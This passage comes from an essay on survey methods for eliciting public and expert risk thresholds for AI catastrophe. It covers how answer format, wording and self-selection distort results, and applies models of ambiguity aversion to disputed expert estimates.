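Ben is easier to misjudge. At a weight of 80%, his own 1% belief still contributes 0.2%, which is twice his threshold of 0.1%. He therefore looks like someone with an absolute rule against gambling with humanity, though he would accept a 0.1% risk if he believed the risk was that low.

Cameron and colleagues recommend follow-up questions to check whether respondents believed the scenario. In their survey, Americans could choose one of two illness-prevention programmes or neither, then said when they would begin to value each programme's benefits highly. The researchers compared these answers with the timing in the scenario and simulated what people would have paid if they had fully believed the scenario.

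The correction depends on how accurately the follow-up question measures what people believed. Someone could believe that a disease would start at 70 and still value protection from it today for peace of mind, which the researchers would mistake for disbelief. When researchers ask what risk of catastrophe people had in mind, someone who refused an AI offer for another reason might report a high one to make the refusal sound sensible.

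Whether to correct the answers depends on their purpose, as with the overweighting of small risks. Cameron and colleagues give the example of a toxic waste site where a third of respondents think the risk is ten times the official figure. Correcting their answers shows what a clean-up would be worth to them if they believed that figure, but not how they would vote.

### Asking for both numbers

Researchers can also ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is and, separately, what chance they would accept. Coleman and colleagues paired questions this way when they asked how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority. The answers give each person's belief and threshold, and nobody has to assume a probability they disagree with.

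The main problem is that people may adjust their estimate of the risk to justify the level of risk they say they would accept, or the reverse. Suppose Dan opposes AI because he expects to lose his job. When a survey asks him about extinction, he says the risk is 20% and that he would accept 1%, although neither number has anything to do with why he opposes AI. His answers are consistent, so checking them for contradictions won't reveal the problem.

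Researchers could ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept, in random order, to see whether the first answer affects the second. Asking the questions a few weeks apart would be better still, because people would be less likely to remember their first answer. Researchers could also give a random half of the sample information that changes how likely they think a catastrophe is. Information about likelihood alone gives people no reason to change how much risk they would accept, so if that answer changed too, the two questions would not be measuring separate things.

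Both questions also have to be about the same outcome. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of their answers refers to literal extinction. Someone might put 1% on extinction and 4% on disempowerment, and accept a 2% risk of extinction. Comparing that 2% with their combined 5% would wrongly suggest that they find the risk of extinction unacceptable.

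### Varying the risk at random

In the third design, each respondent sees one stated risk, chosen at random. The share of respondents who accept each risk then shows how thresholds are distributed, as described earlier.

To allow for scenario adjustment, a researcher can include each person's own belief in the model:

```
log(share accepting / share refusing)
    = a − b × log10(stated risk) − c × log10(believed risk)
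```

Here b measures how much acceptance falls when the stated risk is ten times higher, and c does the same for the risk people believed in beforehand. If everyone took the stated risk at face value, their earlier beliefs would make no difference and c would be zero. If people act on a mixture of the two figures, b / (b + c) is the weight they give to the stated one. (This model averages the logarithms of the risks, whereas the table above averages the risks themselves.)

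Suppose b is 0.6 and c is 0.4, so people give the stated risk a weight of 60%. Among those who believe the risk is 10%, half accept a stated risk of 0.1%. Their median threshold appears to be 0.1%, but the risk they had in mind was higher:

```
0.1^0.6 × 10^0.4 ≈ 0.63 (in percent)
```

Their real median threshold is therefore about 0.6%, six times the apparent one.

The researcher needs to know how likely each person thinks a catastrophe is, and whether that person would accept AI's benefits at one stated risk. The belief should preferably be measured in a survey some weeks earlier, so that the stated risk can't influence it. Four groups could be given risks of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and a fifth should be offered the same benefits with no risk. The fifth group can't go into the equation because zero has no logarithm, but its refusals show how many people reject the package for reasons other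 than the risk. With about 390 people per group, as in the earlier calculation, the survey would need almost 2,000 respondents.

This design randomizes only the stated risk. People who believe AI is dangerous may also be more cautious by temperament, which would make c positive even if they all took the stated risk at face value. The researcher would then correct for an adjustment that respondents never made. Giving some respondents information that changes their beliefs would help with this too, because part of the variation in belief would then be random.

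Random figures can also be hard to believe. Cameron and colleagues point out that a scenario may be plausible to the average respondent but unrealistic to others. Anna, who thinks the risk is 20%, might take a stated 5% seriously and dismiss 0.01% as propaganda. The weight she gives the stated figure would then vary between offers, but the equation treats it as constant.

Finally, this method estimates the distribution for a group rather than anyone's own threshold.

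### A belief that fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million

Measuring beliefs is harder than these designs suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament described in its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

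In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities. They included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X":

| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
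| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Noetel puts the risk of dying on a single flight at 1 in 30 million. A median respondent who would accept a 0.1% risk of extinction would therefore oppose AI based on one survey and support it based on the other.

The institute changed the answer format and the use of examples at the same time, so the surveys can't show which mattered more. People may think of percentages as numbers from 1 to 99, which makes 2% feel like a very low answer. The examples may also have lowered estimates by suggesting that rare events have odds in the millions. A survey could separate these explanations by splitting people into four groups, answering either in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the examples.

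Some people may misread the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because readers can mistake a larger X for a larger risk. A very worried respondent might therefore have written a very large number. A question with a fixed denominator avoids this problem, such as "In how many of 10 million possible futures does AI kill everyone?"

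The lower figures aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The tournament forecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI is about a fifth of the public's 2% but more than 100,000 times its 1 in 30 million.

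AI Impacts argues that the researchers it surveyed did not write 5% to mean a tiny probability. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, which would be strange if 5% meant "almost never". Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, although one would expect them to have encountered other examples of rare events and lowered their estimates. These are good reasons to trust that researchers meant what they wrote, but they are less reassuring about the public, since the college graduates had also said 5% before they gave odds in the millions.

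Thresholds presumably depend on the format too, though nobody seems to have tested this. If the format changes beliefs and thresholds by the same factor, a survey that uses one format for both can still show correctly who would go ahead. But asking for beliefs in percentages and thresholds as "1 in X" could make almost everyone look like an opponent of AI.

### Smaller changes in wording

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher in its 2023 survey one of three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results in detail:

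| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | Not given here |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but with random assignment the groups should have had similar beliefs. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The share who gave more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.

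AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, whatever the wording. That is reasonable, and the twofold difference between wordings is very small compared with the effect in the public surveys. The difference still matters for anyone whose maximum acceptable risk is between 5% and 10%, because the wording determines whether they appear to be for or against AI.

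### Does asking about extinction suggest it?

Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He argues that their framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. But naming a mechanism might not make the question more neutral, since the question that mentioned a loss of control had the highest median answer.

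Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation, before any mention of extinction. This order makes it less likely that the topic drove sceptics away, but it doesn't show what people would have said if nobody had raised the subject.

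Researchers can measure whether people are aware of the danger from AI without mentioning AI in the question. Existential Risk Observatory asks roughly 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who listed AI, robots or computers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

Far more people give AI some chance of causing extinction when a survey names it than list it unprompted. Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults in June 2023 for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and estimated that only 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. People who don't list AI may still think it could cause extinction, because they may rank three other dangers above it. But Existential Risk Observatory also found that many people gave a probability, sometimes a high one, even if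 they didn't see AI as an existential risk at all.

Rethink Priorities' results changed with the answer format. In April 2023, 66% of adults said extinction by AI was "not at all likely". In June, when respondents had to give a percentage, the median was 15%. If opinions hadn't changed, at least 16% of adults would call a chance of 15% or more "not at all likely". The June question covered a longer period, but that hardly explains such a large difference.

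Researchers surveying risk thresholds should ask what worries respondents before mentioning extinction, and record who brings it up unprompted. If those respondents' thresholds resembled everyone else's, there would be less reason to fear that the survey had created the opinions it measured.

### Who comes to answer

About 180 people came to a Harvard event in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, but so large a gap is probably due mostly to who chooses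 to attend such a talk.

Before the talk, 57% of the 89 respondents put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% or more. Someone with that belief would oppose going ahead even if they would accept a 30% risk. A show of hands on pausing AI would therefore have revealed almost nothing about how much risk the audience would accept.

The question itself may have raised their estimates. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the AI Impacts question did not require. They also chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", instead of writing in a number. Ben's belief of 1% would fall in the same range as a belief of one in 30 million, so answers in this form are useless for studying low thresholds.

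Beliefs also changed within about an hour. The median estimate rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. An easy way to test whether people adjust their threshold when their beliefs change would be to ask for it before and after such a talk.

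AI Impacts did more to avoid self-selection. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Fifteen percent replied, and they could still differ from those who didn't. But respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group, so the result is unlikely to come from people with a special interest in the danger.

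### How to read a distribution of thresholds

People tend to give percentages in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so Ben would probably report his 0.1% threshold as 0% or 1%. If he writes 0%, he is counted with the people who refuse on principle. If he writes 1%, his threshold equals his belief and he no longer appears to oppose AI. A cluster of answers at 1% may therefore mean only that 1% is the smallest number most people think of writing. The most common answer to Rethink Priorities' question about the likelihood of extinction was also around 1%.

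An answer of 50% can be even less informative, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Psychologists call the resulting excess of 50% answers the fifty-fifty blip. Mandel and Irwin (2023) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that this was less of a problem when they presented probabilities as numbers rather than words. Offering "don't know" as a separate answer should reduce the problem further.

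A few answers of 50% from people who don't know can dominate the mean. If 90 people have thresholds that average 1.5% and another ten write 50%, the mean rises to 6.4%, while the median hardly changes.

Ordinary mistakes also raise the mean, because someone whose real threshold is 1% can overstate it by many percentage points but understate it by at most one. If everyone's threshold were 1%, but a third of people wrote 0.1%, a third 1% and a third 10%, the median would be 1% and the mean 3.7%. Answers to real surveys about beliefs are skewed in the same way. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the mean was 26% and the median 15%, so its researchers recommend showing the whole distribution. The gap between mean and median may partly reflect real disagreement, so it doesn't prove that the high answers are mistakes.

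Errors matter even more when researchers compare beliefs with thresholds. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 1% and would accept 2%, so nobody should oppose AI. If each answer is independently equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high, a third of people will report a risk higher than the one they say they would accept, and will look like opponents.

Asking the same people again a few months later would show how much of the spread in reported thresholds is error. Suppose the logarithms (to base 10) of the reported thresholds have a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two surveys is 0.4. If people's thresholds haven't changed and their errors in the two surveys are unrelated, only 40% of the variance reflects real differences between people. If the reported and real thresholds both follow a bell-shaped distribution on this scale, about two-thirds of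 the reported ones would lie within a factor of ten of the median, but two-thirds of the real ones would lie within a factor of about four. The second survey shouldn't follow too soon, because if people remember and repeat their first answers, their errors would look like real differences.

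## What changes when experts dispute the probability?

Most of the survey questions discussed so far give respondents a single figure for the risk, such as 1%. But published estimates run from a fraction of 1% to 100%, so no single figure can honestly describe expert opinion. Respondents who were told about the dispute would have to decide how to interpret it as well as how much risk to accept.

### How far apart are the experts?

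AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% in 2023. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, some as high as 100%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

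The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100. It counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial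 Intelligence* (2026) used the broadest definition of catastrophe.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 1% to 25% (middle half) |
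| 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm | 2025 to 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Part of this spread comes from differences between the questions rather than from disagreement. The panel's median rises fivefold when the question assumes rapid progress. When the 272 experts assumed that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, 18 risks were above 10%, compared with five when they assumed practical safeguards. A survey that offers 20 extra years of life should probably use the panel's figure for rapid progress, since slow progress is unlikely to bring such a benefit. One of Hanania's readers similarly argued that an AI able to cure all diseases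 is also much more likely to be able to kill everyone.

Other differences between the estimates reflect real disagreement. If progress is rapid, the panel's median probability that a tenth of humanity dies is 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so its figure for the next ten years should lie between the two. Hubinger's estimate for the same decade is more than twice as high, even though he was estimating extinction, which is less likely.

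Experts also have no agreed way to settle the dispute. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains in the same article why designing a deadly virus is much easier than making one that works.

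### Why "5%" and "1% to 25%" are different offers

Suppose one group of respondents reads that the risk is 5%, and another reads that it is between 1% and 25%, the range that covers the middle half of the AI researchers' estimates. The 5% might look like a fair summary of that range because it is five times the lower end and a fifth of the upper end.

But a respondent who considers every figure in the range equally likely would act on the average, 13%. One who spreads the odds evenly by ratio, so that the risk is as likely to be between 1% and 5% as between 5% and 25%, would act on about 7.5%. Someone who accepts risks of up to 6% should therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second, even if they don't mind uncertainty.

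A researcher has to keep the average estimate the same across groups to find out whether people object to the dispute itself. For example, one group could read that all experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, and another that half say 1% and half say 19%.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ambiguity aversion is the preference for known probabilities over unknown or disputed ones. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, describes the best-known example. There are two urns, each with 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown mix. You pick a colour and an urn, and win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is your colour.

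Many people prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they bet on. If they avoided betting on red in the unknown urn because they thought it had fewer than 50 red balls, they should prefer that urn when betting on black. They avoid it for both colours, so no single probability of drawing red can explain their choices.

A simple way to describe such people is that they consider the best and worst estimates and give the worst one more weight. If half the experts say 1% and half say 19%, a person who averages them acts on 10%. A person who gives the worse estimate a weight of 0.7 acts on:

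```
0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 1% = 13.6%
```

If both have a threshold of 12%, the first accepts and the second refuses. If all the experts said 10%, both would accept, because there would be no worse estimate for the second to emphasise.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separated two things that the 0.7 mixes together. In their model, a person first works out how good the gamble would be if each group of experts were right. They then convert each result with a curve, φ, and average the converted values according to how likely they think each group is to be right. Let B be the value of the world with AI, with catastrophe at 0 and present life at 1. If the person thinks both groups are equally likely to be right, they accept when:

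```
½ × φ(0.99 × B) + ½ × φ(0.81 × B) > φ(1)
```

If φ is a straight line, the person acts on the average risk. If it flattens as the value rises, the bad case reduces the total by more than the good case adds to it, so the person is ambiguity averse. The curve φ(x) = −1/x⁸, for instance, gives almost the same answer as the 0.7 weight when the experts are far apart:

| What the experts say | Average | Risk acted on, 0.7 weight | Risk acted on, smooth model |
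|---|---|---|---|
| All say 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half say 5%, half say 15% | 10% | 12% | 11.2% |
| Half say 1%, half say 19% | 10% | 13.6% | 13.7% |

With the 0.7 weight, the extra caution grows in proportion to the gap between the experts' estimates. In the smooth model, it grows roughly with the square of the gap, so small disputes add little caution.

The smooth model also shows that a researcher could easily mistake someone's belief about which experts are right for ambiguity aversion. Someone who thinks the pessimists have a 70% chance of being right will also act as if the probability of catastrophe were 13.6%, even if they aren't ambiguity averse. They might have good reasons for that belief, such as suspecting that optimists are more likely to work for AI companies.

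A person who simply averages the experts' estimates could also refuse the disputed offer because they hope to learn more. With a threshold of 12%, B is about 1.14, so going ahead at an average risk of 10% is worth about 1.02. If further research could show which experts are right, the person could go ahead if the risk is 1% and keep their present life if it is 19%. Having that choice is worth about 1.06 on average, so waiting is better if the delay reduces the value by less than 0.04. If all the experts agreed on a well-founded 10%, the person would not have this reason to wait.

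### Do people avoid disputed risks?

*Ambiguity Attitudes* (2015), a review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, found that people tend to avoid ambiguity (unknown probabilities) when a loss is unlikely or a gain is fairly likely, and often seek it when a loss is likely or a gain is unlikely. Most of the experiments used small sums of money, so applying the pattern to extinction is a guess.

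If it does apply, people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely will become more cautious when they hear that experts disagree. People who already expect a catastrophe may find the dispute encouraging, because it means they could be wrong. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery might also reverse the usual reaction. If people come to see death from disease or old age as a likely loss, they could be attracted to the uncertain prospect of a cure.

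In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), the economist Kip Viscusi found that people who receive conflicting estimates of an environmental risk give too much weight to the higher one. The 0.7 weight describes this tendency, though it could also mean that people found the higher estimate more believable.

It also seems to matter whether experts share the same uncertainty or contradict each other. They might all agree that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 19%, or half might say 1% while the other half say 19%. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Laure Cabantous asked French actuaries to price insurance in both situations and when the probability was known. They charged more when experts agreed on a range than when the probability was known, and they charged the most when experts contradicted each other. Conflict suggests that some of the experts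 are incompetent or biased, whereas an agreed range suggests that they know the limits of their knowledge.

A later experiment with American insurers gave a less clear result (Cabantous et al., 2011). For floods and hurricanes, the insurers charged more when experts gave conflicting estimates than when experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they charged less. An AI catastrophe is more like a hurricane than a house fire, since it would hit many people at once. But insurers have to worry about their company going bankrupt, so their prices are only indirect evidence of how people would treat a risk to their own lives.

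Experts' estimates of AI risk are closer to conflicting figures than to a range the experts agree on. The sentence "experts put the risk at between 1% and 25%" obscures this, and respondents might react more strongly if they knew that the figures came from different experts.

### What is it worth to reduce a disputed risk?

Ambiguity aversion can strongly affect whether someone accepts a risk but have little effect on what they would pay to reduce it. Nicolas Treich showed in *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2010) that it raises the value people place on a small reduction in their risk of death, provided that extra money is worth more to them alive than dead. An ambiguity-averse person acts as though death were more likely, and so places less value on keeping money they may not live to spend (the dead-anyway effect). But Treich's numerical example suggests the increase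 is usually modest.

It is small in this example too. The person who acts on 13.6% assumes an 86.4% chance of surviving to spend their money, while the person who averages assumes 90%. If neither values money after death, the first would pay only about 4% more than the second for a small safety measure that lowers the risk by the same amount whichever experts are right.

Many safety measures would probably help more if the danger is large. For example, a measure that halves the risk would lower it from 1% to 0.5% or from 19% to 9.5%, depending on which estimate is right. Someone who averages the two estimates would expect a reduction of 5 percentage points, while someone who puts 0.7 weight on the higher estimate would count it as 6.8. Ambiguity aversion therefore matters much more for measures that protect against the worst case than Treich's result for a fixed reduction might suggest.

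### Could ambiguity aversion explain the Australian refusals?

Jones's model with a gamma of 2 implies that the Australians who refused a 1% risk should have accepted up to 8.6%. Some of them may have read the 1% as a guess that could be far too low.

Suppose someone took the stated figure to mean anything from zero to 10%. With a weight of 0.7 on the worst case, they would act as if the risk were 7% and should still have accepted. They would refuse only if they thought the risk could be above about 12%. That is possible, since a quarter of AI researchers put the risk at 25% or more. But someone who thought every figure from 1% to 25% equally likely would refuse even without ambiguity aversion, because the average is 13%. Doubt about the stated figure could therefore explain many refusals, mostly by raising the average risk people have in mind rather than by making them dislike the uncertainty.

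### The benefits are uncertain too

Disputed benefits should also make an ambiguity-averse person more cautious, even if everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose half the experts think AI would raise the value of life from 1 to 1.3, and half think it would add nothing. A person who averages the two forecasts values the world with AI at 1.15 and has a threshold of 13%. A person who gives the worse forecast a weight of 0.7 values it at 1.09, which lowers the threshold to about 8%.

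However, turning down advanced AI would not make people safe, and the risk that would remain is also uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes from any cause. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the risk of catastrophe this century to AI. The median estimate of AI risk in that case is 2%, which implies about 5% from other dangers. This figure is only rough, because medians don't combine exactly.

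Ambiguity aversion favours whichever option people think is better understood, and that could be developing AI. Suppose experts agreed that the risk of catastrophe with AI was 10%, but half put the risk without AI at 1% and half at 19%. Someone who averages the estimates would see a 10% risk either way. Someone who gives the higher estimate a weight of 0.7 would treat the risk without AI as 13.6%, and would prefer to develop AI even if it brought no other benefits.

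For most people, life without AI is probably the option with the less ambiguous risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for 80 years and pandemics for much longer, whereas nobody has lived alongside machines smarter than humans. Ambiguity aversion would then usually reduce the risk people accept from AI, but by less than if they thought the outcome without AI was certain.

### Is it a preference or a mistake?

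Economists disagree about whether to respect ambiguity aversion or correct for it. Soon after Ellsberg's article, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that people have no reason to fear the unknown urn. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, you have a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix, the same as with the known urn, so it is hard to see why anyone should pay to avoid the unknown one.

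Avoiding ambiguity can also cost people money. Suppose someone would pay at most $40 for a bet on red in the unknown urn, and at most $40 for a bet on black. If a dealer offers them the red bet for $45 and later the black bet for $45, they will refuse both, even though the two bets together cost $90 and are certain to pay $100.

Some ambiguity aversion seems to come from difficulty with probabilities. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007), people who avoided the unknown urn usually also avoided an urn whose mix had been set by a lottery with known odds. The second urn wasn't ambiguous, since combining the odds gave a 50% chance of winning. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) found a much weaker connection, so failure to combine the odds may explain only part of ambiguity aversion.

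Defenders reply that a person with no good basis for a probability isn't obliged to invent one. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, many participants still chose the known urn after reading the argument against doing so. Ellsberg also wrote that some people stood by their choices after thinking them over. If they were making an arithmetical mistake, most of them would probably change their answers once someone pointed it out.

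Raiffa's coin-flip argument is also less convincing for AI than for urns. It works for urns because any mix of balls that lowers the chance of winning a bet on red raises the chance of winning a bet on black by the same amount. Humanity can't place a second bet that pays off if the pessimists about AI are right. And someone who would follow the average estimate when deciding only for themselves might still think that exposing everyone to a disputed danger requires more agreement among experts. That is a view about what justifies imposing a risk on others, so we can't refute it with arithmetic.

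A sensible compromise would be to explain the average to respondents and let them reconsider. If half the experts say 1% and half say 19%, a researcher could show two sheets of 100 possible futures, with catastrophes marked as black dots, one on the first sheet and 19 on the second. The researcher would then explain that the overall risk is 10% if each sheet is equally likely to be right. If people now accept a risk they had refused, their first answer was probably a mistake. If they still refuse, and don't think the pessimists are more likely to be right, researchers should treat the refusal as a preference.

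### A survey that varies only the disagreement

Since about half of Australians refused a 1% risk, an average of 1% is a good starting point. If nearly everyone accepted or refused, the dispute could change few answers. Researchers could randomly assign respondents to one of five versions of the offer:

| Version | Experts on the risk of extinction | Experts on the extra years of life |
|---|---|---|
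| Agreement | All say 1% | All say 20 |
| Agreed range | All say between 0.1% and 1.9%, most likely 1% | All say 20 |
| Small dispute | Half say 0.5%, half say 1.5% | All say 20 |
| Large dispute | Half say 0.1%, half say 1.9% | All say 20 |
| Disputed benefits | All say 1% | Half say 10, half say 30 |

Each version should state that the two groups of experts are equally qualified and that the dispute won't be settled before the decision. Otherwise respondents might trust one group more, or refuse because they want to wait for better evidence. The researchers should still ask afterwards which group respondents thought was right, since some will have an opinion anyway.

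A survey like this would need about 5,500 people per group because the difference to detect is so small. If people give the worse estimate a weight of 0.7, the large dispute raises the risk they act on from 1% to only 1.36%. If acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for every tenfold rise in the risk, this increase would lower acceptance by less than three points.

Researchers could learn more from each person by offering a choice between two AI projects with the same benefits. For one project, half the experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and half put it at 1.9%. For the other, all the experts agree on the risk, which starts at 1% and is raised until the respondent finds the two projects equally good. If that happens at 1.36%, the respondent treats the disputed risk like an agreed risk of 1.36%.

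But putting the projects side by side may exaggerate the effect. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) asked people what they would pay for a bet with a $100 prize on a known or an unknown mix. People who saw both bets offered about $24 for the known mix and $15 for the unknown one, but people who saw only one offered about $18 for either. In a real decision about AI, people would compare a disputed risk with life without AI, not with a second AI project whose risk everyone agreed on. The five-version survey is closer to that decision, so it should provide the main estimate of how much the dispute matters. The paired choice could then help show which kinds of people react to it most.
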